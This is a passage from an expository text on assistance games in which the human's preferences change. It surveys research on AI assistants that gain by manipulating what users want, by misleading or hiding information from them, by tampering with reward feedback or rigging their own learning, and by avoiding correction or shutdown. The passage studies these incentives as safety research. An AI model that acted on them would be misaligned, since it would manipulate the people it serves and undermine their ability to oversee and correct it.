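Apart from the names, this problem is identical to Bob's. The numbers are the same, each action has the same effect on θ, and there is only one world state. Any general rule that chooses an objective from this structure alone must therefore treat Bob and Diana alike. If the assistant should leave Bob alone and the trainer should nudge Diana, the rule will give the wrong answer in one of the two cases.

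A designer could get both cases right with a rule that names each of them, such as one that always sides with natural Bob and energized Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is easy in small examples. But a social media feed may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and designers can't foresee every case and write a rule for it.

The argument also works only if the two cases have different right answers, and the right answer in Diana's case is unclear. She may have good reasons for not wanting to be bothered, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her could be paternalistic. They rate leaving her alone as more or less desirable and nudging her as hard to assess. Someone who agrees could apply the rule "do nothing" to both Bob and Diana without making an obvious mistake. A stronger comparison would replace Diana with a severely depressed person who refuses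 all help but, after recovering, is glad that someone persisted. Few people would accept a rule that always left this person alone, and the same table of numbers could describe their case.

A more serious objection is that Bob's and Diana's problems are identical only because the model leaves out what distinguishes them. The assistant may be giving Bob false beliefs, whereas Diana's workout may improve her health without misleading her. If the world state recorded the accuracy of each person's beliefs, the two problems would differ.

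*An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to manipulate our beliefs*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes the reward function that the person intends from the one that the agent currently follows, which the agent adjusts in response to human feedback. It also models the person's beliefs separately. The author concedes that a simpler model could capture the effect of changing beliefs, but argues that modeling them separately helps to show when an agent would gain by lying.

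Carroll and colleagues agree that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but reply that in practice nobody can record every morally relevant fact or get people to express all of them as rewards. There is also a difficulty in principle, because a variable for the accuracy of Bob's beliefs is just another number until someone specifies that lower accuracy is worse. Even then, the variable may not distinguish an assistant that wins Bob over with true stories chosen to frighten him from a trainer who gets Diana off the couch with true stories about heart attacks.

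People could supply some of the missing information themselves. In a DR-MDP, R_θ scores the assistant's actions and the state of the world, but not changes from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest an extension in which it could score those changes too. Tired Diana might then give a low score to being nudged but a high score to becoming energized, while natural Bob would give a low score to becoming a conspiracy theorist. This would separate the two cases without relying on a designer's opinion of exercise or conspiracy theories. However, Bob might approve of his conversion once it had happened, and the designer would have to choose between his earlier and later judgments. Richer models can therefore distinguish Bob from Diana, but someone still has to decide which facts to include and whose judgment of them to use.

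### An assistance game in which θ changes

The DR-MDP differs from an assistance game in two central ways. It assumes that θ and the way it changes are known, and it models the person's behavior as part of the transition function T rather than treating the person as a player.

Carroll and colleagues think that assuming θ is known strengthens their conclusion, because the normative ambiguity then does not come from uncertainty about what people want. They also say that one might learn a DR-MDP from data by running a reward-learning method on people in many different states of mind, then fitting T to records of how such people change over time. This works only under the strong assumptions that different people can share the same states of mind and change according to the same probabilities, and that the records show each person's state of mind.

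The example in the paper that comes closest to having a human player uses a version of the cooking video game Overcooked. A person and a robot make soup together, and θ, between 0 and 1, says how much the person likes putting onions in pots relative to delivering finished soups:

reward = change in score + θ · (onions delivered) + (1 − θ) · (plates delivered)

The person comes to like whatever they do. Each onion they deliver moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. If θ starts at 0, delivering three onions raises it to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, and delivering one plate then lowers it to about 0.44. The robot cannot change θ directly, but it can block the plates until the person starts delivering onions, which raises θ.

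Restoring both the human player and the uncertainty about θ gives an assistance game with a changing reward. The following version is a construction, which neither Carroll and colleagues nor Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define:

- S, Θ, Aᴴ, Aᴿ and P₀ are the same as in the 2016 game, except that the θ drawn from P₀ is now only the starting value, θ₀.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of the next state and the next reward parameter, given the current ones and both players' actions.
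- R_θ(s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the reward according to someone with parameter θ.
- U is a rule that uses these rewards to score the whole course of events, and both players receive the score.

As before, only the person sees θ, but they now see its current value at every step. The 2016 game is the special case in which θ′ always equals θ and U is the discounted sum of rewards. In that game, defining the reward also determines what the players are trying to maximize, but when θ can change, a designer has to specify U separately.

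The person's action aᴴ appears in T because people can change their preferences by acting on them. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. They also cite evidence that people form some preferences only when asked about them. In the new game, the office worker could therefore change what they want by making items as a signal, and the assistant could change it by asking a question.

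### What happens to the assistant's belief

The 2016 game could be reduced to a single-agent problem because the person saw θ only once, at the start. Now the person receives new private information at every step. How much the assistant has to track depends on U.

If U scores each step by the θ at that time, the reduction still works. Once the players know the current state and θ, earlier values of θ affect neither future rewards nor future transitions, so an imaginary coordinator can ignore them. The number of hidden states is still |S|·|Θ|, or 54 in the two-recipe kitchen. The assistant needs only the current state and its belief b about the current θ. After each step, its new belief in each θ′ is proportional to

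Σ_θ b(θ) · P(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, aᴴ, aᴿ)

where P(aᴴ | s, θ) is the probability that someone with parameter θ would have acted as the person did. The drift-aware learner used a similar rule, but its probability of a switch, h, was a constant. In this game, the probability can depend on what the assistant does.

The assistant can therefore become certain about θ by changing it. Suppose it thinks Bob is equally likely to have θ_natural or θ_influenced. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he will have θ_influenced one step later, and if it does nothing, he will have θ_natural. Either way, the assistant will then know his θ without having learned what he wanted before.

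If U scores every step by the starting parameter, θ₀, whether the game reduces to the original one depends on how the person behaves later. It does if θ affects the world only through the person's actions and the person always acts to satisfy θ₀, even after they stop wanting what it describes, because changes in θ then make no difference. If the person acts on the current θ instead, the assistant has to track both parameters, because θ₀ determines the score and the current θ determines what the person does. The kitchen then has 27 × 2 × 2 = 108 hidden states. Other objectives may depend on the whole sequence of parameters, and with two recipes there are 1,024 possible sequences of length ten.

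### A person who expects to be influenced

The coordinator's solution also assumes that the person will carry out their half of the plan. When θ is fixed, they have no reason not to, since the score is their own reward. If θ can change, the person may want to stop the assistant from maximizing the score.

In Bob's example, with three steps and U equal to real-time reward, influencing him three times scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, so the assistant should influence him. But Bob starts with θ_natural, under which three rounds of conspiracy theories are worth −300 and doing nothing is worth 30. If he could switch the assistant off before it started, he would accept any penalty below 330 to do so, even though switching it off would reduce the score they supposedly share.

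Bob also has a reason to lie, unlike the person in the 2016 game, who had a reason to teach. Suppose the assistant relies on Bob to say how bad the conspiracy theories would be for him. If he truthfully answers −100, the assistant will influence him. If he gives any number below −170, the total for influencing him falls below 30 and the assistant will leave him alone. Bob has to exaggerate more in longer games, since an answer of −1,000 would protect him in a game of up to 12 steps but not in one of 13.

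Carroll and colleagues discuss this kind of strategic reporting in response to defenders of real-time reward, who might say that Bob's rating should grow with the horizon if he truly objects to being influenced. They point out that a converted Bob could raise his own ratings in return, and that the original and converted Bob could each keep raising their ratings forever to exceed the other's. An assistant that anticipates such exaggeration has to discount strong objections, even sincere ones.

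## Why an assistant can gain by changing what a person wants

The obvious way to repair the assistance game is to keep the shared payoff, let θ change and pay both players the real-time reward:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (over all H steps)

Here θ₀ is the person's reward parameter at the first step, θ₁ at the second, and so on. The objective is appealing because the person living through each moment is the one who judges it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) recommends something similar, arguing that machines can keep up with changing values if they serve "the current preferences of current humans".

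Some existing systems already have a similar objective. Carroll and colleagues point out that many recommender systems learn by trial and error to maximize total engagement over time, and that each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A chatbot trained to collect as many thumbs-up as possible over a conversation would have much the same objective.

The assistant can affect θ, and some values of θ produce higher totals than others. Russell writes that a machine might set out to change people's preferences "to make the preferences easier to satisfy". The book's main example is a social media algorithm that maximizes clicks. It does better with predictable users, and Russell argues that people with extreme political views are more predictable. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) adds that a platform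 may have more content for some tastes than for others, and that a strong taste may produce more engagement than a mild one. Russell's later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists removing the incentive to change preferences among the open problems for assistance games.

The argument depends on the system being rewarded for clicks over time. An algorithm rewarded only for the next click would gain nothing by giving up that click to change what the user wants.

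### Influence in the office game

In the paperclips-and-staples game, strong preferences are easier to satisfy than weak ones. The best batch is worth 50 to someone with θ = 0.5, but 90 to someone with θ = 1, who cares only about paperclips.

Suppose the game lasts H rounds, and the assistant knows θ and can make one batch per round. In any round, it can instead persuade the person to care only about paperclips from then on. If it leaves a person with θ = 0.5 alone, it earns 50H. If it persuades them in the first round, it earns 90(H − 1), which is more whenever H is at least three.

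The same calculation applies to Bob, whom the assistant can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Over H steps, leaving him alone yields a total reward of 10H. Influencing him at every step yields 100(H − 1) − 100, because he objects only to the first step, which gives −100, and each later step gives 100.

| Horizon | Office worker left alone | Office worker persuaded | Bob left alone | Bob influenced |
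|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **50** | 0 | **10** | −100 |
| 2 | **100** | 90 | **20** | 0 |
| 3 | 150 | **180** | 30 | **100** |
| 10 | 500 | **810** | 100 | **800** |

The assistant could have made 90 paperclips all along, so persuasion raises the score without making the office more productive. Judged by the original θ of 0.5, three rounds with persuasion are worth 0 + 45 + 45 = 90, compared with 150 for three mixed batches. Persuading the person to care only about staples would raise the score just as much, because the gain depends on how extreme the preference is, whichever item it favors.

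Discounting future rewards doesn't necessarily remove the incentive. If the game never ends and each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the assistant still gains from persuasion whenever γ is above 5/9.

The assistant in the original game is uncertain about θ, but uncertainty does not remove the incentive to change what the person wants. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An assistant that knew θ perfectly would earn about 67.8 per round on average. An assistant that persuaded everyone to care only about paperclips, without first learning anything about them, would earn 90 per round after the first, and its total would be higher from the fifth round on. The shared payoff was supposed to give the assistant a reason to learn what the person wants, but under real-time reward the assistant can earn more by changing it.

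### Defining influence

To make the comparison with an inactive assistant precise, Carroll and colleagues assume that doing nothing is always one of the assistant's options, and they call the policy of always choosing it π_noop. They then define three terms:

- The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequence θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} when the assistant follows π_noop.
- A policy π influences the reward if it gives this sequence a different distribution, that is, if P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).
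- An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the reward.

Preventing a change therefore counts as influence. If the office worker would have come to prefer staples anyway, an assistant that keeps θ at 0.5 influences the worker, while one that lets θ change does not.

The word "every" in the third definition matters when there is a tie. Someone with θ = 0.2 gets 72 per round from staples. Over five rounds, leaving them alone earns 5 × 72 = 360, and persuading them to care only about one item earns 4 × 90 = 360. Influence is then optimal, but there is no influence incentive, because leaving the person alone is equally good.

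An assistant can have an influence incentive without trying to change θ. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that only rewards acting at random. If random actions happen to change θ, this objective creates an influence incentive, even though changing θ is not itself rewarded. An earlier, narrower definition by Everitt and colleagues requires that the agent could raise its score by controlling θ. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt that accidental influence is generally harmless.

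The definitions also do not specify whether influence is bad. A good tutor influences a pupil, and Russell argues that a useful household robot could hardly avoid affecting what its owner wants. Banning all influence would therefore rule out most useful assistants.

### Why a long horizon favors influence

In both examples, influence loses reward once and then gains a fixed amount each step. Persuading the office worker gives up one round's reward of 90 and gains 40 per round, so it increases total reward when H is above 90/40 = 2.25. For Bob, the loss is 200, because the first step earns −100 instead of 100, and the gain is 90 per step, so the threshold is 200/90, or about 2.22.

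Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for what they call two-reward problems, which have a finite number of states and no randomness. The person starts with one reward parameter and can move to only one other. The move is permanent and happens only if the assistant takes a particular action in a state it can reach.

The theorem compares long-run averages of real-time reward per step. If some policy earns a higher average after the change than the assistant could ever earn without making it, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

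The proof works like the office calculation. Reaching the right state and changing the person takes a fixed number of steps, so the assistant loses at most a fixed amount C in doing so. It then gains at least ε per step on average. Over H steps its advantage is roughly εH − C, which is positive once H is above C/ε. The long-run averages exist because a deterministic policy in a finite problem without randomness must eventually return to an earlier situation and repeat the same cycle forever. Only finitely many such policies leave the person alone, so there is a single horizon long enough for the assistant to do better than all of them.

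This makes Russell's remark precise. An assistant that plans far enough ahead will gain by giving the person a preference that is easier to satisfy, if it can. The office game fits the theorem exactly. Bob's case does not, because he changes back whenever the assistant does nothing, but the same arithmetic applies. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and it doesn't give the planning horizon needed for a real person, whose preferences may change at random and in many directions. It applies equally to a tutor whose reluctant pupil comes to love mathematics.

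### The robot that blocks the plates

Even a small gain per step is enough, because only the ratio C/ε matters. The Overcooked example shows how this might happen in an ordinary shared task, without any persuasion.

Suppose the person starts with θ = 0, so they enjoy delivering plates but not onions. Each soup needs three onions and one plate and adds 25 points to the score. If the person carries the plates and the robot carries the onions, each soup is worth 25 + 1 = 26. If the person instead enjoyed delivering onions and carried those, they would make three enjoyable deliveries per soup rather than one, and each soup would be worth 25 + 3 = 28.

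The robot can bring this about by blocking the plates, because the person also cares about the score and will eventually deliver onions instead. θ moves halfway to 1 with each onion, so the three onions in the first soup are worth 0, 0.5 and 0.75 to the person. Their total of 1.25 is more than the 1 the person would have got from a plate. The onions in the second soup are worth about 2.8 in total, and those in later soups are worth close to 3. If the team loses one soup to the standoff, the robot makes up the loss after about 15 soups.

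Carroll and colleagues derive the robot's incentive from the reward function and did not train a robot to see whether it would find this strategy. But the example shows that influence doesn't require deceit or a gullible person. The person acts sensibly throughout and ends up enjoying the work. They would give different answers before and after the change if asked whether the robot had done them a favor.

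### Does a shorter horizon help?

If long horizons create the incentive, a natural response is to shorten them. In the extreme case, the myopic objective, the assistant picks the action with the highest reward at the current step, according to the person's current θ. A myopic assistant would never persuade the office worker, because it would give up a batch worth 50 and get no immediate reward in return. It would also not try to change what Bob wants, although if he were already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy material.

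Carroll and colleagues describe a debate about whether to keep systems myopic. Krueger and colleagues (2020) and a 2023 paper on manipulation argued for doing so, but Everitt and colleagues (2021) and Farquhar and colleagues (2022) gave examples in which a system that plans only one step ahead still has an incentive to influence people. Chen (2019), describing work at YouTube, suggested that a longer horizon can remove some kinds of influence. These positions are compatible because the horizon affects influence in three ways.

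A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible without ruling any out. A system trained on five-step interactions can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps, whether that strategy is manipulating someone or teaching them a difficult idea.

A longer interaction also gives the assistant more time to recover what it loses by influencing the person. The assistant can convert Bob in a single step, but it gains from doing so only if there are at least three steps.

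However, an assistant with a longer horizon also counts the later harm of its influence. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which users click on more than ordinary news but which makes them lose trust in the recommendations. Suppose a trusting user values news at 5 and clickbait at 8, but one piece of clickbait permanently destroys their trust, after which they value news at 2 and clickbait at 1.

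A myopic recommender picks clickbait because it earns 8 immediately and news earns 5, but this leaves the user disillusioned. Over ten steps the recommender earns 8 + 9 × 2 = 26, whereas showing news throughout would have earned 50. A recommender that plans two steps ahead shows news first, because news followed by clickbait earns 13 and clickbait followed by news earns 10. If it makes a new two-step plan after every step, it postpones the clickbait forever. If the interaction ends after a known number of steps, the best plan is to show news until the last step and then clickbait, because there are no later steps in which the loss of trust could reduce the reward.

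The myopic recommender influences the user without planning to. It considers only one step, and θ changes after that step, so to detect the influence we have to compare the user's preferences over the whole time the system is in use, not just over its planning horizon. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulations, a myopic recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less than a long-horizon one did.

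The advice to keep systems myopic therefore works for influence that requires giving up some reward at first, but not for influence that raises reward immediately. The advice to lengthen the horizon works if the harm eventually lowers the reward, as it does when disillusioned users stop clicking. It fails if the influenced person stays just as easy to please forever, like Bob.

A single kind of influence can go through all of these stages as the horizon grows. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence takes two steps to work, with a reward of -10 at each. After that, the reward is 9, then 8, then 7, and so on, eventually becoming negative. With a horizon of one step, the influence is impossible. From two to five steps, it is possible but yields less total reward than doing nothing. From six to fifteen it yields more, and from sixteen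 on it yields less again. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and no even one, though they don't expect anything like it in practice.

A designer has to choose one horizon for all kinds of influence. A longer horizon might stop a recommender from showing clickbait but let it learn to make users addicted. No horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people, and a very short one also prevents the assistant from doing anything useful that requires preparation.

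A system's horizon can also be hard to tell. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube's recommender in 2016 was myopic in form. For each possible recommendation, it predicted how much longer the user would watch in that session, and it picked the video with the highest prediction. But that time also depends on what the system recommends next, so a video that makes people want to watch several more will get a high prediction.

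Suppose the company repeatedly deploys the recommender, collects data on how long people watch, and retrains the predictor. Each round of data measures the current policy's long-run performance, and choosing the video with the highest prediction improves on that policy. This process is called policy iteration, a standard method for solving long-horizon problems. If the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session, even though the system chooses only one video at a time. Nobody knows how close real systems get to this policy, because predictions are imperfect, users change for other reasons, and platforms filter and reorder the recommendations. Still, a designer who wants a myopic system has to check both what the reward measures and how far ahead the system plans.

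### Could real-time reward be right after all?

A defender of real-time reward can accept these calculations and deny that they reveal a problem. On this view, the assistant should convert Bob if the numbers are right, because he gains far more from conspiracy theories after his conversion than he loses during it. If that conclusion seems absurd, the defender can reply that the numbers must be wrong and the example is contrived.

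Carroll and colleagues reply that the numbers are plausible and that a simple example is enough to show that an objective can fail. The result also doesn't depend much on the numbers. The assistant gains by influencing Bob over a long enough horizon, provided that the converted Bob rates the conspiracy theories higher than the original Bob rates being left alone. If Bob objects more strongly at first, the gain only takes longer to appear. The examples don't show how often real systems face such incentives or act on them, which requires experiments to measure.

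If Bob rated the first step far below −100 because the prospect horrified him, as the defender might say he would, he would be exaggerating strategically, and his converted self could do the same. His rating would also depend on how long the assistant was going to run and how much his converted self would enjoy the remaining steps, so it would no longer measure how bad the first step is for him.

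Real-time reward also rests on two assumptions that philosophers and economists dispute. One is that the value of a life or an afternoon is the sum of the values of its moments. Russell notes that researchers originally added up rewards for mathematical convenience, and that people's preferences need not work this way. Someone might prefer five moments worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five worth 10 each, although the sum is lower. Russell describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds, and on another occasion for the same 60 seconds plus 30 more in slightly warmer water. Most chose to repeat the longer version, although it involved more total discomfort.

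If rewards are not added up over time, whether to influence Bob depends on what replaces addition. If only the best moment counts, the case for converting him becomes stronger, and doing so is worthwhile with just two steps. Converting him is never worthwhile if only the worst moment counts. Carroll and colleagues accept adding up rewards over time, but they question the assumption that the ratings of different selves can be compared.

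If we divide both of converted Bob's ratings by 20, he rates conspiracy theories at 5 and being left alone at −5. He still prefers the same action, but influencing him no longer benefits the assistant, however long the horizon, because each later step yields 5 instead of the 10 that the assistant would get by leaving him alone. Using the real-time objective therefore requires knowing whether converted Bob's enjoyment is worth 100 or 5 on the original Bob's scale, and neither version of Bob can say. The office game's formula also assumes that rewards can be compared in this way, since it treats a paperclip as worth exactly twice as much to someone with θ = 1 as to someone with θ = 0.5.

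One could choose a scale that removes the incentive. If each version of the person rates their best available outcome at 1 and their worst at 0, no version is easier to satisfy than another. In the office, leaving the person alone would earn H and persuading them would earn H − 1, so the assistant would never gain by persuading them, and the same is true for Bob. But choosing this scale is also a judgment about how to compare selves, and it isn't obviously a better one. A severely depressed person who wants to be left alone, and is left alone, would count as no worse off than the same person after recovery, so an assistant using this scale would have no reason to help them recover.

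## Changing the preference compared with changing the evidence about it

An assistant can change θ by persuading the office worker to care only about paperclips. It can also leave θ unchanged and change the evidence about it, for example by hiding the wire for staples so that the worker makes paperclips and appears to prefer them. The assistant may make 90 paperclips in either case, but only persuasion makes the worker want them.

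Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. As before, someone with θ = 0.5 makes one of each item, someone with θ = 1 makes two paperclips, and the assistant then makes a batch. Leaving out the worker's own two items, the average value of the batch is:

| What the assistant does first | Value it expects | Value by the original θ | Value by the final θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | 70 | 70 | 70 |
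| Hides the wire and allows for having done so | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Hides the wire and treats the paperclips as a free choice | **90** | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Persuades the worker to care only about paperclips | **90** | 67.5 | **90** |

An assistant that only watches learns θ and makes a batch worth 50 or 90, which averages 70. If it hides the wire, everyone makes two paperclips, so it learns nothing about θ. An assistant that accounts for this acts on the average θ of 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 67.5 on average, which is 2.5 less than if it had only watched.

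The same reasoning applies to any assistance game with a fixed θ and a correct model of the person. The reward depends on the true θ, and the assistant's belief affects it only through the assistant's choices, so poorer evidence cannot improve the result. Nor can the assistant expect to push its belief in a direction it prefers. If b(θ) is its current belief and o is what it observes after taking action a, then

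Σ_o P(o | a) · b(θ | o, a) = b(θ)

An assistant that gives θ = 1 a 50% chance will, on average, still give it a 50% chance afterward, whatever it hides.

This formula requires the assistant to use the same model to predict observations and to interpret them. The assistant in the third row correctly predicts that hiding the wire will produce paperclips, but interprets them as if the wire had been there. Its belief in θ = 1 rises from 50% to 100% every time, so it expects to gain 20 by hiding the wire, but it actually loses 2.5. If its predictions contained the same error as its interpretations, it would see no advantage in hiding the wire, though it would still draw the wrong conclusion if the wire happened to run out.

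### When a helpful assistant hides something

Even an assistant with a correct model may do best by hiding something from the person. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which θ is fixed but neither player sees the whole state. The assistant "interferes" if it gives the person a less informative view than it could have given with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. The paper proves that if the assistant sees nothing the person cannot see, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference. It also identifies three reasons for an assistant to interfere.

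One reason for an assistant to hide information from a person is that it knows something it can't convey any other way. Suppose a person is choosing a version of a software package from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions will work. The assistant can help by removing the others. A person who knows that the assistant does this learns more from the short list than from the full one. The assistant doesn't need to remove anything if it can tell the person which versions work.

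An assistant may also mislead a person to find out what they want. In an example from the paper, a person cares a lot about whether a computer has a graphics chip and only a little about who made its main processor. Neither of the two available computers has a graphics chip, so if the person knew this, their choice would reveal only their preference about the processor. If the assistant falsely presents one computer as having a graphics chip, the choice reveals the stronger preference, which the assistant can use later. Again, the assistant doesn't need to mislead the person if they can state the preference.

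The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better, so people who read the summary expect the better setting to be worth 4. If people choose according to the exponential formula described earlier, with β = 1, those who read the summary choose correctly 98% of the time and earn 3.93 on average. Those who read the manual choose correctly 99.9% of the time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, and earn 3.86 on average.

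In all three cases, the assistant serves the person's true θ. The person might still resent the imaginary graphics chip, but the definition of interference excludes that resentment because it compares only actions with the same immediate reward.

### Feedback tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended reward function from the implemented one, which the machine maximizes. People often train or update the implemented function with feedback, and feedback tampering means influencing this process inappropriately. In their example, a machine on a grid is supposed to collect diamonds, but its implemented function initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and stepping on certain tiles changes it directly. A standard learner uses the tiles to make the function reward both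 rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

One remedy is "direct learning", in which the machine tries to maximize the intended reward function itself and treats whatever people do as data about it. Everitt and colleagues give the assistance game as an example. They analyze direct learning with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects:

- The intended reward parameter, θ, has arrows to every reward and to every piece of data. No arrow leads into θ.
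- Each of the machine's actions has arrows to the next state and to the next piece of data.
- Each state has arrows to its reward and to the next state.
- Each piece of data has arrows to the machine's later actions, because the machine can take it into account.

Data can affect reward only by informing the machine's later actions, so the machine's only reason to alter the data is to make them more informative about θ. This can still cause harm, since Everitt and colleagues note that a machine might forcefully interrogate someone to learn more about their preferences.

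The result assumes that the data do not directly change the world, that the reward does not depend on the data, and that the data reveal nothing about how the world works. An assistance game may not satisfy these assumptions because the person's actions are data, but they also change the world and can earn reward. For example, the assistant may want the office worker to make paperclips because paperclips are useful, regardless of what making them reveals about the worker's preferences.

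The machine also needs a correct rule for how θ produces the data. A designer has to supply this rule, because the machine never observes θ or the true rewards and so cannot learn the rule from experience. The usual rule, that people choose almost rationally, does not describe data that the machine has corrupted. A wrong rule can also lead the machine to treat a valid correction as uninformative. Similarly, Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a machine learning what people value has reason to obey a shutdown command if the command carries information about which actions are valuable, but that errors in the machine's model of the possible rewards can remove that reason.

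Another remedy, which does not require the machine to infer θ, is for it to plan at each step with its current reward function, as though that function will govern all its later actions. In the grid, the machine then neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles. If it planned with its current function but expected its later actions to follow a different one, it would have a reason to prevent the change, so it would avoid the user.

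### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, ask more generally when a machine can gain by steering what it learns. They describe a learning process as a rule ρ that gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) after a complete history h of actions and observations. As *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, an earlier post on the same project, points out, this description covers any method of learning rewards, including cooperative ones. The machine tries to maximize its reward according to the function it ends up with. The paper defines three kinds of process:

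- A process is **riggable** if the machine's policy can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidates weighted by their final probabilities.
- It is **unriggable** if, from any point in the history, this average is the same under every policy.
- It is **uninfluenceable** if the environment μ fixes the probability of each reward function and the machine only infers which environment it is in. In symbols, some rule η satisfies P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h).

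Here "uninfluenceable" describes the learning process, whereas Carroll and colleagues use the word for the reward itself.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and the answer settles the matter. Wanting to be a banker brings a reward of 10 and wanting to be a doctor brings 1, because banking is easier. If the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, since each parent recommends banking half the time. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career.

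If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. Suppose asking the mother also costs 1:

| Whom the child asks | Score if banking is right | Score if medicine is right | Score by the career the parent names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | **9** (banker) |
| Father | **10** | **1** | 1 (doctor) |

The child would do better by asking the father, whichever career is right, but asks the mother because that makes the easier reward the one that counts. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that another policy is sure to do better according to every candidate reward function.

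They prove that an unriggable process never leads an optimal machine to do this. A process is riggable if and only if some relabeling of its candidate reward functions that preserves weighted averages would make the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. The proof assumes a finite number of actions, observations and steps.

Their other main theorem connects the two safer properties. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the set of possible environments is large enough, as the set of all deterministic environments always is, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behavior.

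Unriggable learning can still be unsafe, despite the theorem. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and the machine is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it earns a point if its opponent wins. The side whose win it is rewarded for is still equally likely to be white or black, so the process is unriggable. But the machine will swap the rewards, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. By the theorem, some uninfluenceable process with different reward functions would produce the same behavior, but those reward functions can be ones that nobody would choose. In the career example, one of them is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

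Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. As an illustration, a machine might be told to maximize the reward described in a sealed envelope. If someone wrote the description an hour ago, the machine cannot influence it. If someone will write it an hour from now, the machine can write its own. But if the instruction refers to what someone would have written had the machine never been turned on, nothing the machine writes can change the reward it is supposed to maximize.

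The test takes place in a small grid where a machine can visit either parent, collect money as a banker, or collect a stethoscope as a doctor. It loses 0.1 reward on most turns. The "counterfactual" learner uses the reward function it would have learned by going straight to the mother, so it treats the mother's answer as correct.

| Likely answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual learner's score |
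|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner wastes time asking a question whose answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would make the money worthless.

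### What happens when θ can change

These guarantees depend on some fact about the person's reward that the assistant cannot alter. Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis to "a fixed, intended task". If the assistant can change θ, their diagram must include an arrow from the assistant's action to the person's next θ, and another from that θ to the reward. This path does not pass through any later action of the assistant, so the assistant may have a reason to change θ as well as to learn about it.

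The process also becomes riggable if the assistant learns and serves whatever θ the person has at the end. In the office example, the expected θ is 0.75 if the assistant leaves the worker alone and 1 if it persuades them. More accurate inference does not prevent this, because the assistant can infer θ perfectly in both cases. A correct model of the person removes the gain from hiding the wire, but it may make persuasion more effective.

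The assistant can plan by the person's current θ, as though it would govern all the assistant's later actions, even if θ will change. But this remedy assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the assistant's actions. A person's θ also affects what the person does, so the assistant might still change it to make them a more useful partner, as judged by their current θ.

### Could something more stable take the place of θ?

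The envelope example suggests two possible replacements. The first is the person's θ at the start, which is already fixed, like the description written an hour ago. The second is the θ they would have had without the assistant, like the description someone would have written. The assistant cannot change either, but both can be hard for it to learn. Later behavior reflects the person's current θ, so the assistant needs a correct model of how θ changes to infer an earlier one. It can estimate the second only if the causes of preference change work the same way whether or not it is present.

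How a person would respond to each possible policy is also a fixed fact. An assistant could know exactly which θ would follow from anything it did and still not know which θ to serve.

A more ambitious proposal adds a higher-level parameter, φ, which determines how the person scores whole courses of events, including changes in θ. This parameter might represent the person's settled values, or what they would want under ideal conditions. If φ never changes, the problem becomes an ordinary assistance game again, with (s, θ) as the state and φ as the hidden parameter. The assistant would then influence θ only when φ favored the result, and if its model were correct, it would gain nothing by distorting the evidence about φ.

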